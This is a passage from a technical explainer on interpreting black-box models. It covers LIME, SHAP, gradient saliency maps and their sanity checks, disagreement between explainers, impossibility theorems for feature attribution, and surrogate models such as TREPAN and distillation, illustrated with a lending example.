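This measures fidelity, since it does not use the true labels. For text, the copies are the document with random words deleted, and for photographs, they are the picture with patches greyed out. Using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

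LIME can expose a bad model that scores well on a test. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied it to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In LIME's explanation of one post's classification, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to that archive, which would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

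But the line can be wrong. Suppose an applicant has lived at her address for three years and the ensemble gives her a score of 0.4. Her score would be 0.5 with two or four years, and 0.6 with one or five. The best straight line through these points is flat, so LIME would report that years at the address have no effect, when any change would raise her score. *Why Should I Trust You?* acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and suggests measuring how well the line fits and showing the user the result. The coefficients also depend on $\sigma$ and on which copies the program happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users of LIME against overlooking this kind of uncertainty.

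Burkart and Huber put LIME under surrogate models, separately from their explainer function, because the line it fits could itself make predictions. But the lender never uses the line to predict, and LIME still takes a model and a case and returns an explanation, as an explainer function does. If the line had to match the ensemble for all applicants, it would be a global mimic.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

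Shapley values instead measure how much each input contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the lender used only income and debt, and take an applicant it approved with a score of 0.80. The expected score is 0.30 for someone about whom the lender knows nothing. It is 0.50 if the lender knows only this applicant's income and 0.40 if it knows only her debt. How much each fact adds depends on which one the lender learns first:

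| Order of learning | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 0.30 for income and 0.20 for debt, which add up to the gap of 0.50. The order matters because the two facts interact. Income alone adds 0.20 and debt alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, and the method splits the extra 0.20 equally between them. If the model just added up a separate term for each of several independent inputs, there would be no extra to split.

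With more inputs, the same average runs over all possible orders. If $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected score when the lender knows only the inputs in $S$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

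*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several existing methods together under this formula and called the result SHAP. Its main theorem is that, among explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The numbers plus the model's average output equal its actual output. A missing input gets zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its number does not go down.

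Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of $v$ for every subset of inputs. The lender's four inputs have 16 subsets, but thirty inputs have more than a billion, so programs estimate Shapley values from samples. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for arbitrary models, uses LIME's weighted regression with a different formula for the weights. They show that LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values.

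The theorem specifies how to divide $v$ but not how to compute $v$. "The expected score if the lender knows only the income" could be an average over the debts of all applicants, or only over the debts of applicants with that income. Researchers call the first interventional and the second conditional or observational. The two differ when inputs are correlated.

Suppose the ensemble ignores postcode, but this applicant lives in a postcode with high incomes. The average score is 0.30, and knowing her income raises it to 0.50. In the conditional version, knowing only her postcode raises it to 0.40, because the postcode suggests a high income, and knowing both gives 0.50. Postcode therefore adds 0.10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to a Shapley value of 0.05. In the interventional version, its value is zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic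 Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees a zero for an input that the model ignores. *Null importance* (2026) notes more generally that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of $v$.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version but, to make it computable, assume that the inputs are independent, which in effect produces the interventional version. An investigator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race has to find out which version the software computed. Otherwise she may confuse a model that uses race with one that uses something correlated with race, as Rudin saw happen in the analysis of COMPAS.

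### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

A neural network's score $S$ changes smoothly enough with its inputs $\mathbf{x}$ to have a useful gradient, $\partial S / \partial \mathbf{x}$, which measures how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. Colouring each pixel of an image by its gradient produces a saliency map. The lender's ensemble has no useful gradient, because its score stays constant until an input crosses a threshold in one of the trees and then jumps.

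A gradient can miss an input that matters. Imagine a score that equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although without $x$ the score would have been zero too. Integrated Gradients, a popular remedy, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ to the real one, and multiplies by the distance:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{\mathbf{x}} + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}))}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\, d\alpha$$

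With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full score. The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information, and users often choose a black image. A black pixel in the photograph then always gets an attribution of zero, however important it is, because it doesn't differ from the baseline.

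Other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation results to recover fine detail.

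### Counterfactuals and dependence curves

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would reverse the decision. A program searches for the nearest case $\mathbf{x}'$ that the model would approve:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'} \; D(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') \quad \text{subject to} \quad b(\mathbf{x}') = \text{approve}$$

For the applicant with a debt of 16,000, the search might return the same application with a debt of 12,000. The lender can confirm the answer by submitting that application to the ensemble.

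A partial dependence plot is a global explanation built from the same kind of query. To draw the curve for debt, a program sets every past applicant's debt to 5,000, leaves their other facts alone and averages the ensemble's scores. It then does the same for 6,000, 7,000 and so on:

$$\text{PD}_{\text{debt}}(v) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b(\mathbf{x}_i \text{ with debt set to } v)$$

A partial dependence curve is an average, so it can hide opposite effects. If five more years at an address raised the score by 0.1 for half the applicants and lowered it by 0.1 for the rest, the curve would be flat. Individual conditional expectation curves avoid this by drawing one line per applicant instead of averaging. Hall and colleagues list partial dependence as unreliable when inputs interact, as in this example, and also when they are correlated. When inputs are correlated, the average includes the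 ensemble's scores for improbable applicants, such as someone who earns 15,000 and owes 200,000. Individual curves also include such scores.

These explainers differ in whether their output can be false. Once the lender has submitted the altered application and seen the ensemble approve it, the counterfactual is true of that model. But it covers very little. It doesn't show whether a higher income would also have worked, or even whether the ensemble would approve a debt of 11,000, unless a monotonicity constraint guarantees it. It also has to be checked again when the lender retrains the model. An individual curve is a set of such facts about one person. LIME's line is an approximation that covers every application in a neighbourhood, and it can be wrong about many of them, as with the applicant who had spent three years at her address.

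Shapley values and gradients are harder to classify. If computed exactly, they correctly describe averages and slopes, but people usually want to learn something else from them, such as whether paying off a debt would help.

### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including the large image classifier Inception v3, with random numbers, one layer after another from output to input. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original, using several measures of similarity. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled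 labels. This network's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so a map that looked the same for it as for a properly trained network could not be showing how images relate to their labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps did not change in the first test, however much of the network was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

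In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction, became unrelated to the original almost at once. The outline stayed visible partly because the method multiplies by the input image. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could therefore mistake a randomized network's map for a meaningful one.

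*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. This criticism of the original test is fair, because if a photograph contains only one object, most maps will highlight that object whatever the weights are. But it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a separate theoretical analysis which found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

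Researchers still run the test, but they interpret passes and failures more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps. Because the test has known shortcomings, the paper uses it only as a complement to others. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on the measure of similarity. It randomised a network that produces its own explanation map. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but their top tenths of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks are in different places.

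Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass them and still tell people nothing useful for their task. The tests also don't cover deception, and other research has shown that people can deliberately make some explainers produce misleading explanations.

### When two explanations of one decision conflict

A lender who runs both LIME and SHAP on the same refusal may get two different lists of reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies how often this happens. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. Nearly all said they check whether the explanations pick out the same top inputs, in the same order and with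 the same signs, rather than compare the raw numbers, which are on different scales. One recalled two explanations that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against a loan refusal.

The researchers then measured agreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common:

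$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Stricter versions count an input only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both.

Feature agreement was among the higher scores for a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk ratings from seven inputs. It had to be at least 60%, because the researchers compared the top five inputs, and any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. The correlation between full rankings is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, it was negative for a number of defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Agreement was lower still on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has twenty inputs. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position.

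For images, agreement between methods varied with the unit of explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP both scored patches of the image and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

A further study asked people to choose between conflicting explanations. The paper reports 24 participants in one place and 25 in another, about half from universities and half from industry. Each saw five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. Overall, participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, but this doesn't measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers had picked the pairs to show different levels of it. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule to choose between explanations, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They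 chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because methods that compute different quantities need not match. Krishna and colleagues' results on the COMPAS data fit this view. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The first two measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in an input, and the other two measure how much of the score an input accounts for. For example, a score can be very sensitive to a rise in debt from zero, even though a debt of zero accounts for none of the score.

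*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement in particular to how a method fills in the inputs it treats as unknown and how it counts interactions. The two versions of the postcode example differ in how they fill in unknown inputs. The paper proposes dividing the data into regions where explanations agree. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats disagreement as informative about the model, and proposes software for comparing explanations side by side.

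This works well for an analyst with time to investigate, but it is less help to someone who has to write four reasons on a refusal notice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) earlier proposed adding agreement between explainers to the training objective, so that the developer can choose how much disagreement to accept. This changes the model rather than the explainers, and the resulting agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right, since two explainers can share a mistake.

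Even when a lender uses a single explainer, retraining the model on new data can change the reasons given to the same consumer, as Hall and colleagues warn. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no method of ranking inputs by importance can fully prevent this when two inputs carry almost the same information. Suppose a lender records both annual salary and average monthly pay. Two training runs can produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on salary and the other on monthly pay. The ranking of these inputs must then either reverse between the models or be wrong about one of them. The lender can avoid this only by leaving the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. If the inputs are interchangeable, faithful rankings from two training runs will be opposite about half the time. Hall and colleagues recommend treating a group of correlated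 inputs as one when explaining a model, which amounts to accepting an incomplete ranking.

### What a sum of contributions cannot reveal

An applicant who receives an explanation will probably want to use it. If income has a positive Shapley value, she may conclude that a higher income would raise her score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be as unreliable as a guess.

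The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction on some baseline data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

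The problem is easiest to see in a model with a single input. Suppose a score depends only on income, an applicant's score is 0.5 and the average score is 0.3. Completeness then forces the number for income to be 0.2, whether the score is rising or falling at the applicant's income. The positive number therefore doesn't show that earning more would raise the applicant's score.

With more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea in a more general form. They fix how the model behaves close to the applicant in any way they like, and then adjust its behaviour far away until the explanation has any value they like. So for any two behaviours that a person might want to tell apart, such as "rising" and "falling", there are models with the same explanation. Call the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour specificity and the chance of correctly recognising the second sensitivity,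 each in the worst case over all the models in question. For any rule that uses only the explanation,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A perfect rule would score 2, and tossing a coin scores 1.

The theorem applies only if the baseline data include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, as they nearly always do, and the set of possible models is rich enough to contain ones whose explanations mislead. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not, and their explanations are reliable. A monotonicity constraint on income would also exclude the falling model, although the applicant would then know the direction of income's effect without an explainer. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it correctly shows the effect of a small enough change.

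A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. They proved that the sign of the explanation is wrong at least a quarter of the time in a family of very simple one-input models. They then ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained twenty test cases. They used the explanations to judge whether raising an input would increase the score more than lowering it, and whether the score was sensitive to that input at all. To find the right answers, they varied each input over a range around its actual value and recorded the network's output.

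SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. LIME's linear fit is only an approximation, but it approximates the model's behaviour near the case, which is what these questions are about. On images, all the methods were close to guessing.

The theorem is consistent with Shapley values being correct shares of the gap between a prediction and the average, which is how Lundberg and Lee define them. Defending them on that basis is sound, but it gives up most of the uses that people have for them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem does not support. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) observes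 that the literature widely assumes, but rarely states, that an explanation should add information about the model beyond the prediction itself. In the example with one input, the Shapley value adds none, since anyone who knows the score and the average can calculate it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They show that, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, enough queries can determine whether the model is sensitive to an input. In one example, the question is whether a 5% change in ten pixels, where a watermark might be, can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method is practical for a handful of pixels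 but not for a whole image.

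## Global mimics: training a readable model to imitate a black box

Direct queries answer one question about a black box at a time. A lender who wants a description of the whole ensemble can instead collect thousands of its answers and train a second, readable model to reproduce them. Burkart and Huber call this surrogate model fitting. Given $m$ inputs, the developer looks for

$$w^* = \underset{w \in \mathcal{I}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{S(w(\mathbf{x}_1), b(\mathbf{x}_1)) + S(w(\mathbf{x}_2), b(\mathbf{x}_2)) + \dots + S(w(\mathbf{x}_m), b(\mathbf{x}_m))}{m}$$

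This is the formula for ante-hoc learning with the black box's output $b(\mathbf{x}_i)$ in place of the true label $y_i$. $S$ now measures the mimic's error relative to the black box, so minimising it maximises fidelity. The inputs can be the original training inputs or any other sample representative of the black box's usual inputs. If they were all close to one applicant's, the result would be a local surrogate like LIME's line.

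The formula contains no true labels, so the lender can train a mimic on last week's applications, years before anyone knows whether those applicants will repay.

Either the choice of $\mathcal{I}$ or a penalty limits the mimic's size. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that high-fidelity surrogates often become complex and hard to read, and writes the objective as the sum of a fidelity term and a simplicity term. For a tree, the simplicity term could be a penalty on each leaf, like the sparsity penalty on each input of an ante-hoc model.

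### From 500 trees to one

To mimic its ensemble with a single small tree, the lender would do the following:

1. Gather several thousand applications, real or generated.
2. Submit each one to the ensemble and record the output, either the verdict or the share of trees that vote to approve.
3. Fit a decision tree of depth three to these outputs.
4. Submit fresh applications to both models and count how often their verdicts match.
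5. Read the small tree as an approximate description of the ensemble.

The count in step four is an average, so it can hide leaves where the mimic matches the black box poorly. *ReasonX* (2026) gives each leaf of a surrogate tree its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the black box makes the same prediction there. Suppose the lender's mimic matches the ensemble on 950 of 1,000 fresh applications. It could match on 891 of the 900 that reach its larger leaves (99%), but on only 59 of the 100 that reach one small leaf. An applicant in the small leaf would get a rule that predicts the ensemble's decision little better than chance.

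A fidelity of 95% also doesn't determine the mimic's accuracy. The ensemble classifies 900 of the 1,000 test applicants correctly. Because there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. If all 50 disagreements fall among the 900 applicants the ensemble got right, the mimic gets 850 right. If they all fall among the other 100, it gets 950 right. Its accuracy is therefore between 85% and 95%. If disagreements are independent of the ensemble's errors, the mimic gets 45 applicants wrong that the ensemble got right, and 5 right that the ensemble got wrong, so its accuracy is 86%.

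For a black box with accuracy $a$ and a mimic with fidelity $f$, where $a + f$ is at least 1, the same reasoning gives

$$a + f - 1 \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(w) \;\le\; 1 - |a - f|$$

and, if disagreements are independent of errors, an accuracy of $af + (1-a)(1-f)$. The mimic can be more accurate than the black box, but only if most of its disagreements fall on the black box's mistakes.

### Why probabilities teach more than verdicts

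Suppose 260 of the 500 trees vote to approve one applicant and 490 vote to approve another. Both are approved, so the verdicts don't show that the first applicant would have been refused if eleven of those 260 trees had voted differently. Training the mimic on the vote shares, 0.52 and 0.98, provides that information with a single query per applicant. With verdicts alone, the developer would need many queries around the first applicant to find out how close she is to the boundary.

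Training on vote shares also makes a mimic less sensitive to chance events. For example, a past borrower with a score of 0.98 may have lost his job and defaulted. A tree trained on labels may add a branch to account for his default. A tree trained on scores is less likely to do so, because his score reflects how similar borrowers fared. A mimic trained only on scores can therefore be more accurate than the same kind of model trained on the original labels.

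### TREPAN

Generated inputs solve a different problem, that of decision trees running out of data as they grow. If the lender has 1,000 past applicants and every question divides them evenly, five questions leave only about 31 applicants on each branch to determine the sixth. With a black box to label them, the developer can generate as many new cases as needed.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this to build TREPAN, a program that extracts decision trees from neural networks. The paper appeared in the 1995 proceedings of NIPS, a machine-learning conference. TREPAN begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's own outputs. Then it grows a tree one question at a time, always at the leaf where a new question could improve fidelity most. It finds this leaf by multiplying two estimates:

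$$\text{priority of a leaf} = \text{share of cases that reach it} \times (1 - \text{fidelity there})$$

A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 90%, has a priority of 0.04. A leaf that 5% of cases reach, with a fidelity of 50%, has a priority of 0.025. TREPAN therefore expands the first leaf before the second, even though the first has higher fidelity.

To choose the question at a leaf, TREPAN needs at least 1,000 cases that reach it, and it generates more if too few training examples do. For a leaf that follows "income below 30,000" and "debt above 10,000", it would draw random applicants who satisfy both conditions and use the network to label them. It draws the value of each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. This is simple, but it ignores how features are related, apart from the conditions on the path, so some generated applicants may be as improbable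 as those behind a partial dependence plot.

A TREPAN question can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of the following: income above 30,000, debt below half of income, two years at the address". An ordinary tree needs several questions to express this. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it is very likely that nearly all cases there belong to one class. It also stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

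They tested it on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients), recognising promoters, which are DNA sequences that start the reading of a gene (468 sequences), finding protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000 examples) and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (435 members). The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard program, to learn trees from the true labels. The last column treats each task as a choice between two classes and shows what TREPAN's accuracy would have been if its disagreements with the network had been independent of the network's errors.

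| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Accuracy under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 80.4% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 79.0% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 88.7% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. Their accuracy also exceeded the independence figure on every task, so they disagreed with the network disproportionately on cases it got wrong. This is likely because a network makes many of its mistakes near its decision boundary, where a simplified copy is also most likely to disagree with the network. The effect was strongest on the promoters, where the figures imply that the tree was right on about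 60% of the network's mistakes. This helps prediction, but someone reading the tree to learn where the network goes wrong would miss most of its errors.

For protein coding, TREPAN's trees used 10 questions on average and C4.5's used 155. But one TREPAN question can contain several conditions, and counting every condition narrows the gap to 36 against 155. For promoters, TREPAN's trees used more conditions than C4.5's, 23.8 against 11.2. Craven and Shavlik conclude from such counts that the two kinds of tree are equally comprehensible, but this is an assumption because they did not test any readers.

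TREPAN only needs to query the network, so it also works on other black boxes. In his thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied it to ensembles of networks, a network that predicts exchange rates, and one that controls elevators.

### Distillation, and whether the student is readable

Training one model on another's outputs later became popular as a way to avoid running large models, which are slow and expensive, rather than as a way to make models readable. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed "model compression" in 2006, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed the idea in 2015 under the name "distillation". The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

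Distillation often softens the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. With a "temperature" of 2 and two classes, the developer takes the square root of the odds. A teacher that gives 98% to one class has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 87.5%. The minority class now makes up an eighth of the target instead of a fiftieth, so the student learns more from it. Many recipes also mix in the true labels:

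$$\text{loss} = \alpha \times \text{disagreement with teacher} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{error on true labels}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the fitting problem for a mimic if the student belongs to $\mathcal{I}$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the teacher and leaves ordinary training of the student.

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, used distillation to make clinical networks interpretable. Their data covered 398 patients with acute respiratory failure in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, of whom 80 died within 60 days. Each patient had 27 fixed facts, such as the diagnosis on admission, and 21 measurements repeated over four days. The researchers trained several kinds of network and then fitted up to 100 boosted trees, each of depth three, to a network's probabilities. They measured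 performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. For predicting death, the results for one network, an LSTM (a network that reads measurements in order of time), were as follows:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single tree trained on true labels | 0.597 |
| Boosted trees trained on true labels | 0.723 |
| LSTM | 0.773 |
| Single tree mimicking the LSTM | 0.712 |
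| Boosted trees mimicking the LSTM | 0.767 |

Both mimics beat the same kind of model trained on the labels, as expected from the argument about luck. But the advantage isn't dependable. On the second task, which concerned time on a ventilator, the boosted mimic of the LSTM scored 0.736, below both the LSTM (0.772) and boosted trees trained on the labels (0.763). Scores also varied by about 0.06 from one test to the next because there were so few patients.

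Che and colleagues don't report fidelity. A mimic can have the same AUC as its teacher but rank different patients wrongly, so the similar scores don't show that the trees reproduce the network. The two models also had different inputs, because the LSTM received only the repeated measurements and the trees could also use the fixed facts.

It is also doubtful that the boosted trees are readable. To work out one prediction, a doctor would have to answer up to 300 questions and add up 100 numbers. Each tree can combine three inputs, so the ensemble doesn't reduce to one curve per input as an explainable boosting machine does. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble is harder to interpret than a single tree, and offer clinicians a ranking of inputs by importance and a picture of the most important tree. In the most accurate mimic for predicting death, the top input accounts for 3.6%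 of the total importance and the top four for less than 14%. The ranking is itself a post-hoc explanation, so the doctor would be reading an explanation of a mimic of a network. The researchers also tried single trees as mimics, but let them grow until every leaf was pure, so the 0.712 doesn't show how well a tree short enough to read would perform.

Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree (2017), which Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, cite as an earlier interpretable student, is a compromise between a tree and a network. At each branching point it computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns the sum into a probability of going right:

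$$p_{\text{right}}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x} + c)}}$$

The weights $\mathbf{v}$ and the constant $c$ belong to that branching point. A case goes partly down every path, and each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because the output changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can train the whole tree at once by gradient descent, as with a network, using the teacher's probabilities as targets. An ordinary tree has to be built one question at a time. However, a simple question such as "is income above 30,000?" becomes a weighted sum over every input. For small images, a person can at least view the weights as a picture. For a lender with thirty inputs, each branching point would be a linear model with thirty weights, and the reader would need to follow several of them in a row.

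### Additive students

Tan and colleagues used students that are easier to read. They trained neural networks with two hidden layers on five datasets and fitted an additive model, with one curve per input, to each network's outputs. For yes-or-no tasks they fitted the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, which keeps probabilities of 98% and 99.8% well apart. One version of the student builds its curves from boosted trees, as the explainable boosting machine does, and another uses smooth splines. The two performed almost identically, and the table shows results for the tree version.

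| Task | Measure | Network | Additive student | Student's typical distance from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Error (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | Error (lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| Telescope signals | AUC (higher is better) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 1.78 |
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC (higher is better) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.35 |
| FICO credit data | AUC (higher is better) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.15 |

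The last column shows the root mean square difference between the student's and the network's outputs, on a scale that varies by task. On the two medical and credit tasks at the bottom, the student was no less accurate than the network. On bicycle rentals, its error was more than twice the network's, and its predictions differed more from the network's than the network's did from the true values. Curves for single inputs would fit poorly there if, for instance, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. Tan and colleagues call their explanations faithful, which is fair for the FICO student but not for the bicycle rental student.

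An experiment with artificial data shows what happens to interactions that the curves cannot express. The researchers made up a formula that included the product $x_1 x_2$, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any fixed $x_2$, the product averages to zero over $x_1$, so the best additive approximation leaves it out, and the curve for $x_2$ looked the same as it did without the interaction. Another term, $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, averages to $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$, which appeared in the curve for $x_4$ as a peak at zero. A reader of the curves can't tell the first kind of interaction from no interaction. The only sign that something is missing is the student's distance from the network, which rose from about 0.08 to 0.35 when the formula gained its interactions. Adding functions of two inputs to the student recovers some of what is missing but makes the student harder to read.

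Where the curves do fit, they can reveal features of the black box that were not in the student's inputs. In one test, Tan and colleagues trained a network to predict pneumonia deaths from blood oxygen and breathing rate that doctors had sorted into ranges. They then trained the student to predict the network's outputs from only the original, unsorted measurements. The student's curves still had steps at the boundaries of the doctors' ranges.

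On the FICO data, the mimic helped find a fault in the network that a lender could act on. FICO, a credit-scoring company, had encouraged entrants to a 2018 modelling competition to build models in which each of 16 inputs pushed the prediction in a specified direction. The mimic's curves suggested that 15 inputs did so in the network, but that "months since most recent trade open" pushed the wrong way. Tan and colleagues then tested the network itself by changing this input for every case and resubmitting it. The prediction moved in the wrong direction for 70% of cases. Because this test queried the network directly, the finding doesn't depend on the mimic's fidelity.

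### Copies that replace the original

A bank may want the mimic to make decisions as well as explain them. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) proposed this in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* for the Spanish bank BBVA, where two of them worked. Banks often use logistic regression because regulators want to see how each variable affects the result. To make it accurate enough, analysts first combine the raw data into new variables, but these can be so complicated that the model becomes hard to read. The paper proposes training whatever model predicts best, then using a readable mimic, which it calls a copy, in its place. The copy works from the raw data.

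Unceta and colleagues argue that copying differs from ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, data are scarce and noisy, so a developer limits a model's size to stop it from memorising chance patterns. In copying, the black box always returns the same output for the same query, and the developer can generate as many queries as needed. A sufficiently flexible copy can therefore fit all of its training points, and with enough points the remaining error shrinks towards zero. For this reason, they put no limit on the copy's size.

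They tested the idea on 1,328 mortgages that BBVA granted in Mexico in 2015, with 19 facts about each. They generated a million artificial applicants, spread evenly over the possible values, and trained a decision tree on each original model's predictions for them. On real test cases, boosted trees were 79% accurate and their copy averaged 73.9%. A logistic regression with elaborate variables was 77% accurate, and its copy averaged 71%.

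Of the 1,328 borrowers, 1,025 repaid, so a rule that predicts repayment for everyone would be right 77% of the time. Both copies were less accurate than that rule, and even the boosted trees were only slightly more accurate. Accuracy is a crude measure when one outcome is so common, and a copy that identifies some defaulters may be more useful to a bank than a rule that identifies none. But the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that copies retain the original's performance.

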